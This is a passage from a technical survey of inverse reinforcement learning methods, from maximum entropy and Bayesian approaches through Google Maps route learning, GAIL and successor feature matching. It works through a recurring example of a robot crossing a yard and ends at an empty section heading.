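The methods described so far don't explain well why the robot in the yard took route A once and route C once. Feature matching copied both crossings, and maximum margin planning had to treat them as slack. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trace the difficulty to two ambiguities. One policy can be optimal for many rewards, and many policies or mixtures of policies can have the same feature counts. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee makes the second ambiguity harmless for an apprentice that only has to perform as well as the expert. But it matters a lot for predicting which road a driver will take next, because policies with equal counts can make very different predictions.

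Ziebart and colleagues drop the assumption that the expert is optimal, and give every trajectory a probability instead.

### The least committed distribution

Many distributions over trajectories have average feature counts equal to the expert's. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution P is −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), summed over all trajectories τ. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Any other matching distribution would favour some trajectories more than the counts justify. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this principle in 1957.

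A short calculation gives the form of the answer. Attach a list of multipliers w to the feature counts and a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, then maximise

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + w · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − μ_E) + λ (Σ P(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives −log P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + λ = 0, and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(τ)).

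The multipliers are reward weights, since w · f(τ) is the return of a trajectory under a linear reward. Each extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. With only two trajectories, the model is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The weights that satisfy the constraints are also the ones that make the recordings most probable. The average log probability of the recordings is w · μ_E − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is the model's own average feature counts, so the gradient is

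μ_E − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the expert's counts minus the model's. An algorithm can follow this gradient uphill until the difference is zero. When actions have certain outcomes, the function has no false peaks to get stuck on. At the top the counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

Take the ten recorded crossings of the yard again, eight by route B and one each by A and C, with average counts (5.2, 2.0). Start from p = q = 1. The model then gives B a probability of 58% and A and C 21% each, which makes its average counts (5.42, 2.00). The gradient is (−0.22, 0). The model walks too far, so the step penalty p goes up. That makes A rarer than C, the model's grass count rises above 2, and q follows. The climb ends when B is eight times as likely as A and eight times as likely as C:

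3p − 2q = ln 8 and 2q − p = ln 8, so p = q = ln 8, or about 2.08.

An observer who assumed a perfect expert could conclude only that the penalty for a grass cell is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the penalty for a step. Here the expert's lapses, routes A and C, are equally common, which fixes the ratio at 1, and their rarity fixes the size of the penalties. This works only if the expert makes worse mistakes less often, as the model assumes. If the robot took route A once because a gardener was standing on the lawn, the estimate would move as much as if it had taken A by mistake.

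An expert who always takes B provides less information about the weights. Any finite p and q leave A and C some probability, so raising both together always improves the fit. The probability of B is 80% when both are 2.08 and 98.7% when both are 5, and it reaches 100% only in the limit. Fitting therefore pushes the weights towards infinity, and the old ambiguity returns because any ratio strictly between 0.5 and 1.5 leads to the same limit. Ziebart and colleagues use a fitting method that in effect penalises large weights. Such a penalty keeps the weights finite but makes them depend on its strength.

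Trajectories with equal counts have equal returns under every w, so they always get equal probability. Suppose the robot could also take route D, which goes through the flower bed but has the same counts as B. The model would then give B and D a probability of 40% each, even though the expert never took D, and p and q would fall to ln 4.

### Summing over paths without listing them

The number of paths through a road network grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute Z(w) by listing them. Ziebart and colleagues instead use two passes over the map.

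The backward pass starts with a score of 1 at the destination and works outwards. An action's score is exp(reward) for the current state, multiplied by the score of the next state. A state's score is the sum of its actions' scores. After enough rounds, this equals the sum of exp(return) over all paths from that state to the destination. Dividing an action's score by its state's score gives the action's probability.

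The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 on the starting state and carries it through these actions step by step, adding up the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying the expected visits by the features gives the model's average feature counts, which are used to compute the gradient.

Suppose routes B and C share their first few cells and then split at a fork. With p = q = ln 8, the scores of routes A, B and C are in the ratio 1 : 8 : 1. Leaving out common factors, the backward pass adds the scores of B and C to get 8 + 1 = 9 at the fork, then adds A's score to get 9 + 1 = 10 at the gate. The robot therefore heads for the lawn with probability 9/10, and at the fork it takes B with probability 8/9. The forward pass multiplies the probabilities along each route, which gives 0.8 for B and 0.1 each for A and C.

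### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model drivers' choice of route. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments, split the traces into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

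The reward's 22 features measured the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and counted each kind of turn. The model took each trip's start and end as given and used the same weights for all destinations. To save time, it compared each recorded path with a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of every possible one.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
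|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements over every other model are statistically significant at the 1% level. The gain in well-matched trips is about ten percentage points over the fastest route, but only about two over the next-best model. The difference in log probability is more striking, since maximum entropy gave the recorded paths nearly three times as much probability on average. Even so, its predictions missed more than a tenth of the distance on almost half the trips. Some of that error surely comes from the features, which couldn't express a driver's habit of avoiding one particular road at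 rush hour. Ziebart and colleagues list such road-specific features as future work.

Assigning a probability to every path also lets a model predict a driver's destination partway through a trip, which a single best route does not allow. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible destination based on how likely a driver going there would be to start with the path taken so far. A cab heading west, for example, is unlikely to be going to a destination in the east.

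### Choosing paths or choosing actions

The action-by-action rows in the table come from another model of an imperfect driver, which two groups had used in 2007. It fixes the probability of each action separately:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a)),

where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths between two places. One path branches off at the start, while the other two share a first stretch and separate later. Maximum entropy gives each path a third. The action-by-action model gives the first path a half, because it is one of two options at the first junction, and leaves the others a quarter each. On the return trip the junctions come in a different order and the probabilities change.

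The yard is a milder case. With p = q = ln 8 and a fork between B and C, the action-by-action model gives A a probability of 11.1% and C 9.9%, although they have the same reward. With enough branching, the best path may not be the most probable.

Ziebart and colleagues treat this as a defect, but people may not choose among whole paths. If two of the three paths differ by a single block, a driver may well regard them as one route, and then probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter are the better prediction. On the taxi data, the whole-path model matches drivers' routes modestly better. Much larger data from Google Maps, described below, show almost no difference.

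### When outcomes are uncertain

On a road map, a left turn always leads to the same street, but in other problems an action can have random outcomes. For these problems, Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method multiplies each trajectory's score by the probability of the chance events in it. They present this as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Suppose the yard has a ditch. Walking round it gives a return of 0. A jump succeeds half the time, with a return of 3, and otherwise fails, with a return of −100. The average return of a jump is −48.5, so a sensible robot hardly ever jumps. The approximation gives the walk a weight of exp(0) = 1, the successful jump ½ exp(3), or about 10, and the failed jump almost 0. It therefore predicts a jump 91% of the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain the error with a similar example in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy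 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The formula treats the agent as able to choose a lucky outcome, with only a small deduction from its return, here ln 2, or about 0.69. An observer who used this model to learn from a careful expert could wrongly conclude that the expert cares little about getting across.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by changing which entropy to maximise. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action, given what the agent knows when it acts. The policy that matches the expert's counts with the highest causal entropy satisfies

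Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Replacing the log of the sum of exponentials with a maximum turns this into value iteration, a standard way of finding an optimal policy. The 2008 backward pass took the log of an average of exponentials over the outcomes, which one lucky outcome can dominate. The new version takes a plain average. For the jump, the 2008 version gives 2.31 and the new one −48.5. The gradient is still the expert's counts minus the model's, and the two methods agree whenever outcomes are certain. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), extends the principle to games.

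The causal entropy policy also has the smallest possible worst-case prediction error across all expert behaviour consistent with the feature counts, with error measured by the log of the probability the policy gave to what happened. This guarantee assumes the counts are exact, but in practice they are estimated from a limited number of recordings.

In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues test the method on a simulated helicopter. An optimal hovering controller with noise added to its actions produced five demonstration flights of 100 steps each. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller from them, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The best controller under the cost function learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. Ziebart and colleagues show that it always does at least as well when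 costs are quadratic, as they were for the helicopter.

So a learned reward can be used either to predict the expert or to improve on the expert's behavior. Sampling from the fitted policy predicts what the expert will do, including lapses. Computing the best policy for the fitted reward leaves the lapses out, which in the yard means taking B every time. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described causal entropy as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. They also showed that for linear rewards it is equivalent to finding the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. Maximizing that likelihood still makes sense when the reward is a neural network.

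### A probability for every reward

Maximum entropy returns one list of weights, whereas the earlier *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, returns a probability for every possible reward. The observer starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each reward before seeing any behaviour. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each reward's prior probability by the probability of the expert's actions under that reward, which comes from an action-by-action model like the one above.

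An observer of the yard is sure that a step costs 1 and thinks a grass cell is equally likely to cost 0, 1 or 3. The robot chooses its route once, at the gate, and takes B. The probability of choosing B was 27% if grass costs 0, 58% if it costs 1, and 5% if it costs 3. The observer's probabilities for the three costs therefore become 30%, 65% and 5%. A second crossing by B changes them to 17%, 82% and less than 1%. Two identical crossings would send the maximum entropy weights to infinity, whereas the Bayesian observer still allows a one in six chance that grass costs 0. The observer can act on these beliefs by finding the best policy for the average reward, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. After the first crossing, the average cost of a grass cell is 0.81, and B is the best route.

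When there are more than a few candidate rewards, the observer has to sample them. A typical sampler proposes a reward, solves the forward problem to find how good each action would be, and accepts or rejects the proposal depending on how well it explains the data. It repeats this thousands of times, which takes a lot of computation when even one forward problem is hard. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian methods had worked only in relatively simple settings, such as small environments with discrete states.

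Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, connect the problem to an older one in decision theory. Preference elicitation is the task of finding out which events a person prefers and by how much, usually from choices between gambles. An action with uncertain consequences is also a gamble, so an expert's behaviour is a record of such choices, although the observer can't choose which gambles to offer.

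They criticise the 2007 method for an ad hoc link between rewards and actions, and replace it with an explicit model of the expert's consistency:

π(a | s) = exp(η Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q*(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′.

A large η describes an expert who almost always takes the best action, and η = 0 describes one who acts at random. Since η is unknown, it has its own prior, and the sampler estimates it along with the reward.

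Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this on randomly generated environments and mazes, averaging over 100 runs. They computed the best policy for the reward each method inferred, then scored that policy by the expert's true reward. Their main sampler consistently did better than the expert, even when the expert was nearly optimal. Their versions of Ng and Russell's linear program, Ramachandran and Amir's method and Syed and Schapire's game did not, on average. The test suited the new method because the simulated experts chose their actions by exactly the formula it assumes, but it does show that a learner with a correct model of the expert's mistakes can find a better policy than the expert's. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also argue that maximum entropy methods end up neither much better nor much worse than the expert, but that applies to the fitted policy, not to the best policy for the fitted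 reward.

All of these methods need a model of the environment. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) avoids this by estimating the value of each action from what followed it in the demonstrations. It finds only the single most probable reward, and with a flat prior, the search has no local maxima other than global ones. Its two algorithms beat most of the methods they were compared with, even though those methods were given a model of the environment. One exception was a method that builds its own features, which did especially well where there were many features to combine.

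### Route choice in Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, worked on the taxi problem using a map with 200 million states. Their demonstrations were 110 million trips that people made over two weeks using Google Maps navigation, with identifying details removed.

At this scale, summing over all paths is slow, and it can also fail because a road network has loops and therefore infinitely many paths. When the number of paths doubles with each extra step, the sum Z is finite only if the reward for each step is below −ln 2, about −0.69. Barnes and colleagues saw training become unstable when rewards came too close to zero, and they prove a general version of this condition.

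Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, sums over alternatives only near the driver. It first uses a fast shortest-path search to find the highest-reward path to the destination from every point. It then runs the maximum entropy backward pass for H steps, starting from the values of those paths. The resulting policy makes H random choices, then follows the highest-reward path. With H = 0 the algorithm is maximum margin planning, with H = 1 it uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning's action-by-action model, and with unlimited H it is maximum entropy. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest.

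The reward depends on predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit, road type and changes of road name. The designers tried a weighted sum of such features, a small neural network, and a separate adjustable number for every road segment, with a penalty that keeps most of these numbers at zero. All of these models started from Google's existing hand-tuned penalties. The table shows the percentage of driving trips in nine test cities on which the driver took exactly the best route under the learned reward.

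| | Weighted sum | Neural network | Number per segment | Network and number per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian (most probable reward) | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The fastest route matched 40.3% of these trips, and the hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7%. The three probability models are within a percentage point of one another in every column, so the choice among them hardly matters. The design of the reward matters much more, since adding the network and the per-segment numbers to the receding horizon method gains almost five points. The receding horizon method leads maximum entropy by 0.23 points (p = 0.051) and, for mopeds and scooters, leads the next-best method by 0.18 points (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both differences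 statistically significant, although both p-values are above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The improvement over the existing system is much clearer. Worldwide, exact matches for driving rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. Barnes and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 15.9%, and they report a gain of 24.1% for two-wheelers, based on the test cities. An exact match is a demanding standard because the average drive covered about 100 road segments. But it measures agreement with drivers, and the app was already suggesting routes to them, so some of their recorded choices presumably reflect its advice.

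To use the result, Google computes and stores the reward of every road segment in advance, and an ordinary search then finds the best route for each request. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports improvements for users in live experiments but does not give their size.

Many of the largest per-segment numbers corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers used the road regularly, so the model learned a higher reward for it. This improved the routes, but the higher reward comes from the gate being open, not from what drivers value. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some learned rewards don't reflect users' true preferences. As with any full table of features, the per-segment numbers also don't help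 with roads nobody has driven yet.

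## From 2010, learning the features from demonstrations

A learned feature applies anywhere a system can compute it, whereas a separate number for each road segment in Google Maps applies only to that segment. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues had already extended maximum margin planning to construct new features during training, and from 2010 other researchers developed more ways to construct or learn them. In all of these methods, the expert's behaviour was still the only evidence about the reward.

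### Combining simple measurements

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) starts with a large collection of simple component features, many of them irrelevant to the task, and joins the useful ones with a logical "and".

Suppose the owner of the yard doesn't want the robot to cross wet grass, where it leaves ruts, but doesn't mind it crossing dry grass or wet paving. A linear reward with one weight for "grass" and one for "wet" can't express this preference, because it makes the penalty for wet grass the sum of the penalties for dry grass and wet paving, which are both zero. A feature that equals 1 only on cells that are both grassy and wet can express it with one weight. But finding that feature is difficult because there are so many candidates. If a combination can require, exclude or ignore each component, 20 yes-or-no components allow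 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion.

The algorithm starts with no combined features and alternates between two steps.

1. A quadratic program looks for a reward, with a separate number for each state, that makes the expert's recorded actions optimal. Among all such rewards it picks the one closest to a weighted sum of the current features.
2. A regression tree then approximates that reward. It splits the states by one component at a time, for example into grass and paving and then into wet and dry, until the states in each group have similar rewards. Each group corresponds to a conjunction, such as "grass and wet", and these conjunctions are the features for the next round.

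The quadratic program can depart from the current features where the demonstrations require it, and those departures indicate where the tree needs new features. In the yard, the first round might penalise only a few wet grass cells that the robot avoided. Once the tree contains the feature "grass and wet", the next round favours rewards that treat all wet grass alike, including grass far from any recorded route.

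Levine and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with two fast drivers. The "lawful" driver slowed down in the right lane, and the "outlaw" slowed down near police cars. The table shows the results for the lawful driver. Boosted margin planning is Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues' method.

| | Wrong actions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
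| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosted margin planning, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Boosted margin planning | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Abbeel and Ng's method did little better than chance, and both standard versions of margin planning drove at less than half the expert's speed. Levine and colleagues blame the many irrelevant features. They started boosted margin planning with a speed feature they knew mattered. It then matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right lane, which the lawful driver avoided. The percentage of wrong actions differs little between these methods, so it is a poor guide to whether a method has learned the rule. The test also suited feature construction,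 because both drivers followed a rule that combines two conditions.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis tested feature construction independently. In blackjack, with 14 features, it was the best of the existing methods they compared with their own. It also did well on a 32 by 32 grid with 64 features, most of which recorded whether a coordinate was below some value. In tic-tac-toe it failed completely against both a random and an optimal opponent. They don't explain why, but their demonstrator chose at random among equally good moves, which may have caused problems for a method that looks for a single deterministic policy.

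A reward built from the constructed features can be used in any new environment where Levine and colleagues' components are well defined. The designer no longer has to know which measurements matter or how they combine, but still has to supply one that distinguishes flowers from paving, because no combination of "grass" and "wet" picks out the flower bed on route D. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also build conjunctions from predefined components. They report that their method predicts taxi drivers' behaviour accurately from GPS traces.

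### Learning which features matter

The quadratic program requires every recorded action to be optimal, so it may build a feature to explain an expert's mistake. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced that requirement with the maximum entropy model of an imperfect expert. They represented the reward by a Gaussian process, a probability model for an unknown function in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Their measure of how closely the rewards of states x and y go together is

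k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²),

where xₖ and yₖ are the values of feature k in the two states, λₖ is the relevance of that feature, and β sets the overall spread of the rewards. If λₖ is 0, two states that differ only in feature k must have the same reward. If λₖ is 4 and the states differ by 1 in that feature, the correlation between their rewards is e⁻², or about 0.14, so the rewards can be very different. The algorithm fits the rewards and the relevances together, balancing how well they explain the demonstrations against how simple the reward is.

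Levine and colleagues tested this on a 32 by 32 grid of coloured objects. A cell was good if it was within three cells of an object of one colour and within two cells of an object of another, bad if it met only the first condition, and neutral otherwise. The features gave the distance to the nearest object of each colour, and most of the colours could be irrelevant. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned reward led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, even as the researchers added irrelevant colours. The feature construction method learned an overly complicated reward that made the expert's mistakes optimal.

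On simulated highways with yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process did only slightly better than earlier methods on the roads it had learned from, but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had found rewards that worked on the original roads but used the wrong features. Levine and colleagues acknowledge choosing tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect ordinary maximum entropy to do about as well when a designer already has good features. Fitting the model can also stop at a poor solution, so they sometimes had to restart it from several random points.

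### Neural networks as rewards

A neural network can both combine its inputs and decide how much each combination matters. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the weighted sum in the maximum entropy model with a network r_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The gradient of the demonstrations' log probability is

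Σₛ (expert's visits to s − model's visits to s) × ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ.

For a linear reward, the derivative ∂r/∂w is just φ(s), and the formula gives the expert's feature counts minus the model's, as in Ziebart and colleagues' method. In a network, the derivative depends on the parameters, so the features the method matches also change during training. Filters that cover several neighbouring cells let the network compute spatial features from a raw map. The method still needs a model of the environment, because each update requires the expected visits to every state under the current reward.

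For a robot arm with continuous motion and unknown physics, nobody can compute those visits or the sum Z over all trajectories. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), by Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, estimates Z from samples. If a policy produces trajectory τ with probability q(τ), Z is the average of exp(return of τ) / q(τ) over the policy's trajectories.

The quality of the estimate depends on the sampling policy. In the yard, with p = q = ln 8, routes A, B and C have scores in the ratio 1 : 8 : 1, which sum to 10. A policy that chooses each route a third of the time gives sample values of 3, 24 and 3. These average 10, but the average of a handful of samples could be far off. A policy that chooses the routes 10%, 80% and 10% of the time gives a value of 10 for every sample. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between improving the reward and training the sampling policy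 on it, so that the samples increasingly come from high-scoring trajectories. The robot has to practise to produce these samples, but it doesn't need a model of the physics.

Finn and colleagues used the method to teach a real robot arm to place dishes and to pour. They added two penalties to constrain the network's reward. One favours rewards that change at a steady rate along a trajectory, and the other favours rewards that rise as a demonstration approaches its goal. The second penalty suits pouring but would be wrong for a task like patrolling a building, where no moment is closer to the goal than another.

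### Matching everything the expert does

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) starts from the occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

A policy's feature expectations are sums over its occupancy measure, μ(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) φ(s, a). If each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere, the expectation of that feature is ρ(s, a). Matching the whole occupancy measure is therefore the same as Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with these features. The measure also determines the policy, since π(a | s) is the share of visits to s in which the agent takes action a. A learner that matches the expert's measure exactly therefore acts like the expert in every state the expert visits.

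A few recordings can't fill such a table for a robot with continuous motion, because hardly any state occurs twice. Ho and Ermon instead train a discriminator, a neural network that estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner's reward is −log D(s, a), which is higher for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

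In the yard, suppose the learner matches the expert's step and grass counts but takes route D half the time when the expert would take B. The expert uses B in 80% of runs, and the learner uses B and D in 40% each. If the discriminator receives the robot's position and is trained on equal numbers of runs from both, it gives cells found only on B a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third, of coming from the learner. The reward there is about 1.1. Only the learner visits the flower bed, so that probability is 1 there and the reward is 0. Training therefore moves the learner from route D to route B, which matching the original feature counts could not do.

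A discriminator that observes only steps and grass can't make this correction either. One that observes everything, including the time of day, might penalise the learner for crossing at noon if the expert's recordings all came from the morning. The largest difference that the discriminator can detect is

max over f in F of [expert's average total of f − learner's average total of f],

where F is the set of functions that the discriminator can represent. If F contains only weighted sums of φ with weights of length at most 1, this is the distance between the two lists of feature expectations, which Abbeel and Ng's projection method reduces. If F contains every bounded function, the learner has to match the whole occupancy measure. The choice of discriminator thus does the work that the feature list did in the earlier methods. Researchers often penalise a discriminator for changing sharply between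 nearby inputs, which stabilises training but also limits the differences it can detect.

The final discriminator provides little information about the reward. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, and every step earns ln 2, or about 0.69. In a new yard, where each run ends on arrival, a robot trained on that reward would learn to wander for as long as possible. Using log(1 − D) instead gives −0.69 per step and favours the quickest route. Both formulas favour behaviour that resembles the expert's, but they create opposite incentives for how long a run should last, and the demonstrations don't determine which formula the designer uses.

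### Successor feature matching

Training a discriminator against a learner can be unstable, and the repeated reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues return to matching feature expectations, without a discriminator.

They use successor features, which are the expected discounted feature counts from a given state and action onwards. Without discounting, a robot starting on route B has successor features of (5, 2), for five steps and two grass cells. After one step on paving, they are (4, 2). In general,

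ψ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ × (average of ψ(s′, a′) at the next step).

A network can learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the network's estimates after each recorded step until the two sides agree. This doesn't require complete runs, and when γ is near 1, the estimates vary less than direct averages over whole runs.

The feature expectations of the learner are the average of ψ at the start of a run. The network can estimate them from steps in the middle of runs, including runs by older versions of the policy, because

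Σₜ γᵗ [ψ(sₜ) − γψ(sₜ₊₁)] = ψ(s₀),

where ψ(s) is the average of ψ(s, a) over the actions the current policy would take. Each term cancels part of the next, and only the starting value remains.

The algorithm then does not need to search for the reward weights. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, w · (μ_E − μ) is largest for a given length of w when w points in the same direction as μ_E − μ. The gap in feature expectations therefore gives the weights of the reward under which the learner falls furthest behind the expert. The value of an action under this reward is ψ(s, a) · (μ_E − μ), which the existing network supplies. The algorithm shifts the policy slightly towards actions with higher values, recomputes the gap and repeats.

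Abbeel and Ng's projection method also uses a gap as its weights, but it solves a full reinforcement learning problem each time the weights change, whereas successor feature matching takes only a small step. In both methods, the weights describe only the remaining gap and become zero once the learner matches the expert. Successor feature matching therefore produces a policy but no reward that someone could use elsewhere.

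If the features depend only on states, the expert's feature counts can be calculated without a record of actions. Jain and colleagues suggest that demonstrations could therefore come from video or motion capture. They tested the method on ten simulated tasks with three bodies, giving each learner one 1,000-step demonstration from an expert trained by reinforcement learning. The method's mean score, scaled between random and expert performance, was 16% higher than its competitors'. The table shows the raw scores averaged over the tasks for each body, out of a possible 1,000.

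| | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Quadruped (4 tasks) | Walker (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 224 | 168 | 67 |
| IQ-Learn | 4 | 240 | 63 |
| OPOLO | 833 | 315 | 801 |
| Moment matching | 839 | 630 | 511 |
| GAIfO | 831 | 564 | 709 |
| Successor feature matching | 797 | 793 | 834 |

Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions, and IQ-Learn estimates the values of actions directly. Both did badly with one demonstration, even though they had access to the expert's actions. OPOLO, moment matching and GAIfO train discriminators without the expert's actions.

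Most of successor feature matching's lead comes from the quadruped tasks. On the other six tasks, it averages 822 and OPOLO averages 812. It has the best average score on six of the ten tasks, and a discriminator method scores best on each of the other four. Its advantage in reliability when the reinforcement learning algorithm is weaker is more convincing. When Jain and colleagues switched to a weaker algorithm, its overall average fell only from 810 to 793, while GAIfO fell from 676 to 562 and moment matching from 624 to 420. Jain and colleagues wrote their own versions of GAIfO and moment matching, so another team's versions might do better.

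### Which learned features worked

These results depend heavily on how the network learns φ. Jain and colleagues tried six methods, which they ran alongside the training of the policy:

- Forward dynamics features help to predict the next state from the current state and action.
- Adversarial features exaggerate the difference between the learner and the expert.
- Autoencoder features compress a state so that another network can reconstruct it.
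- Inverse dynamics features help to infer which action led from one state to the next.
- Random features come from a network with random parameters that never change.
- Hilbert features place two states far apart if it takes many steps to get from one to the other.

| Features | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
| Adversarial | 593 | 781 | 750 | 731 |
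| Autoencoder | 762 | 639 | 747 | 707 |
| Inverse dynamics | 765 | 155 | 850 | 555 |
| Random | 654 | 605 | 452 | 553 |
| Hilbert | 681 | 210 | 786 | 534 |

Inverse dynamics features worked best on the walker but failed on the quadruped, where Jain and colleagues believe they are hard to learn. Hilbert features also failed on the quadruped, perhaps because the learner's experience keeps changing while the network learns distances from it. Averaged over all ten tasks, random features did about as well as either.

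The main comparison used forward dynamics features, which the researchers found to work best on these same tasks. With any of the bottom three feature losses, successor feature matching would have averaged less than all three discriminator methods. The researchers could see the true scores, but someone with a single demonstration and no reward to check against would have to choose the feature loss in advance.

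### Selecting from a list of candidates

Features inside a network are hard to inspect. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward as a short weighted sum but choose its features automatically. The candidates are the numbers that describe the state, their squares and their pairwise products. Four numbers describe a cart balancing a pole, which gives 4 + 10 = 14 candidates. Matching the averages of all of them means matching the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits. For example, a cart that stays in the middle and one that swings equally far to both sides have the same average position, but the average of the squared position is larger for the one that swings.

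To choose among the candidate features, they assume, as in maximum entropy, that a trajectory's log probability rises in proportion to its return. They estimate each state's probability from the demonstrations, multiply these probabilities along each trajectory, and keep the features that best predict the logarithm of the product. Maximum entropy then finds the features' weights.

| | State only | All candidates | Chosen by hand | Selected automatically | Trained on the true reward |
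|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −468 | −221 | −214 | −217 | −157 |
| Cart and pole | 8 | 115 | 93 | 455 | 500 |
| Two-link arm | −500 | −132 | −500 | −135 | −74 |

Automatic selection is clearly better than using all the candidates only for the cart and pole, but Baimukashev and colleagues found that it brought the visited states closer to the expert's in the other two tasks. It had plenty of data, with 200 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 100 for the arm, yet the arm still needed almost twice as many steps as it did with a policy trained on the true reward.

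The selection rule treats common states as evidence of high reward, which can be misleading. Every run starts at the garden gate, so the robot's visits there aren't evidence that the gate has high reward. The rule also multiplies the state probabilities as if the states were independent, although each state depends on the one before. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2025) continues this approach with compact rewards that a person can read.

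Language models could help when the right feature is missing from the candidates. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes decision trees in which a language model writes new features as code whenever the algorithm needs to split a group of examples. Levine, Popović and Koltun's regression tree could use this method to add a flower detector that nobody had listed. But the 2025 experiments use chess positions, images and text, where the correct outputs are available for training. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm would have to evaluate each new feature against an estimated reward.

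### What learned features still assume

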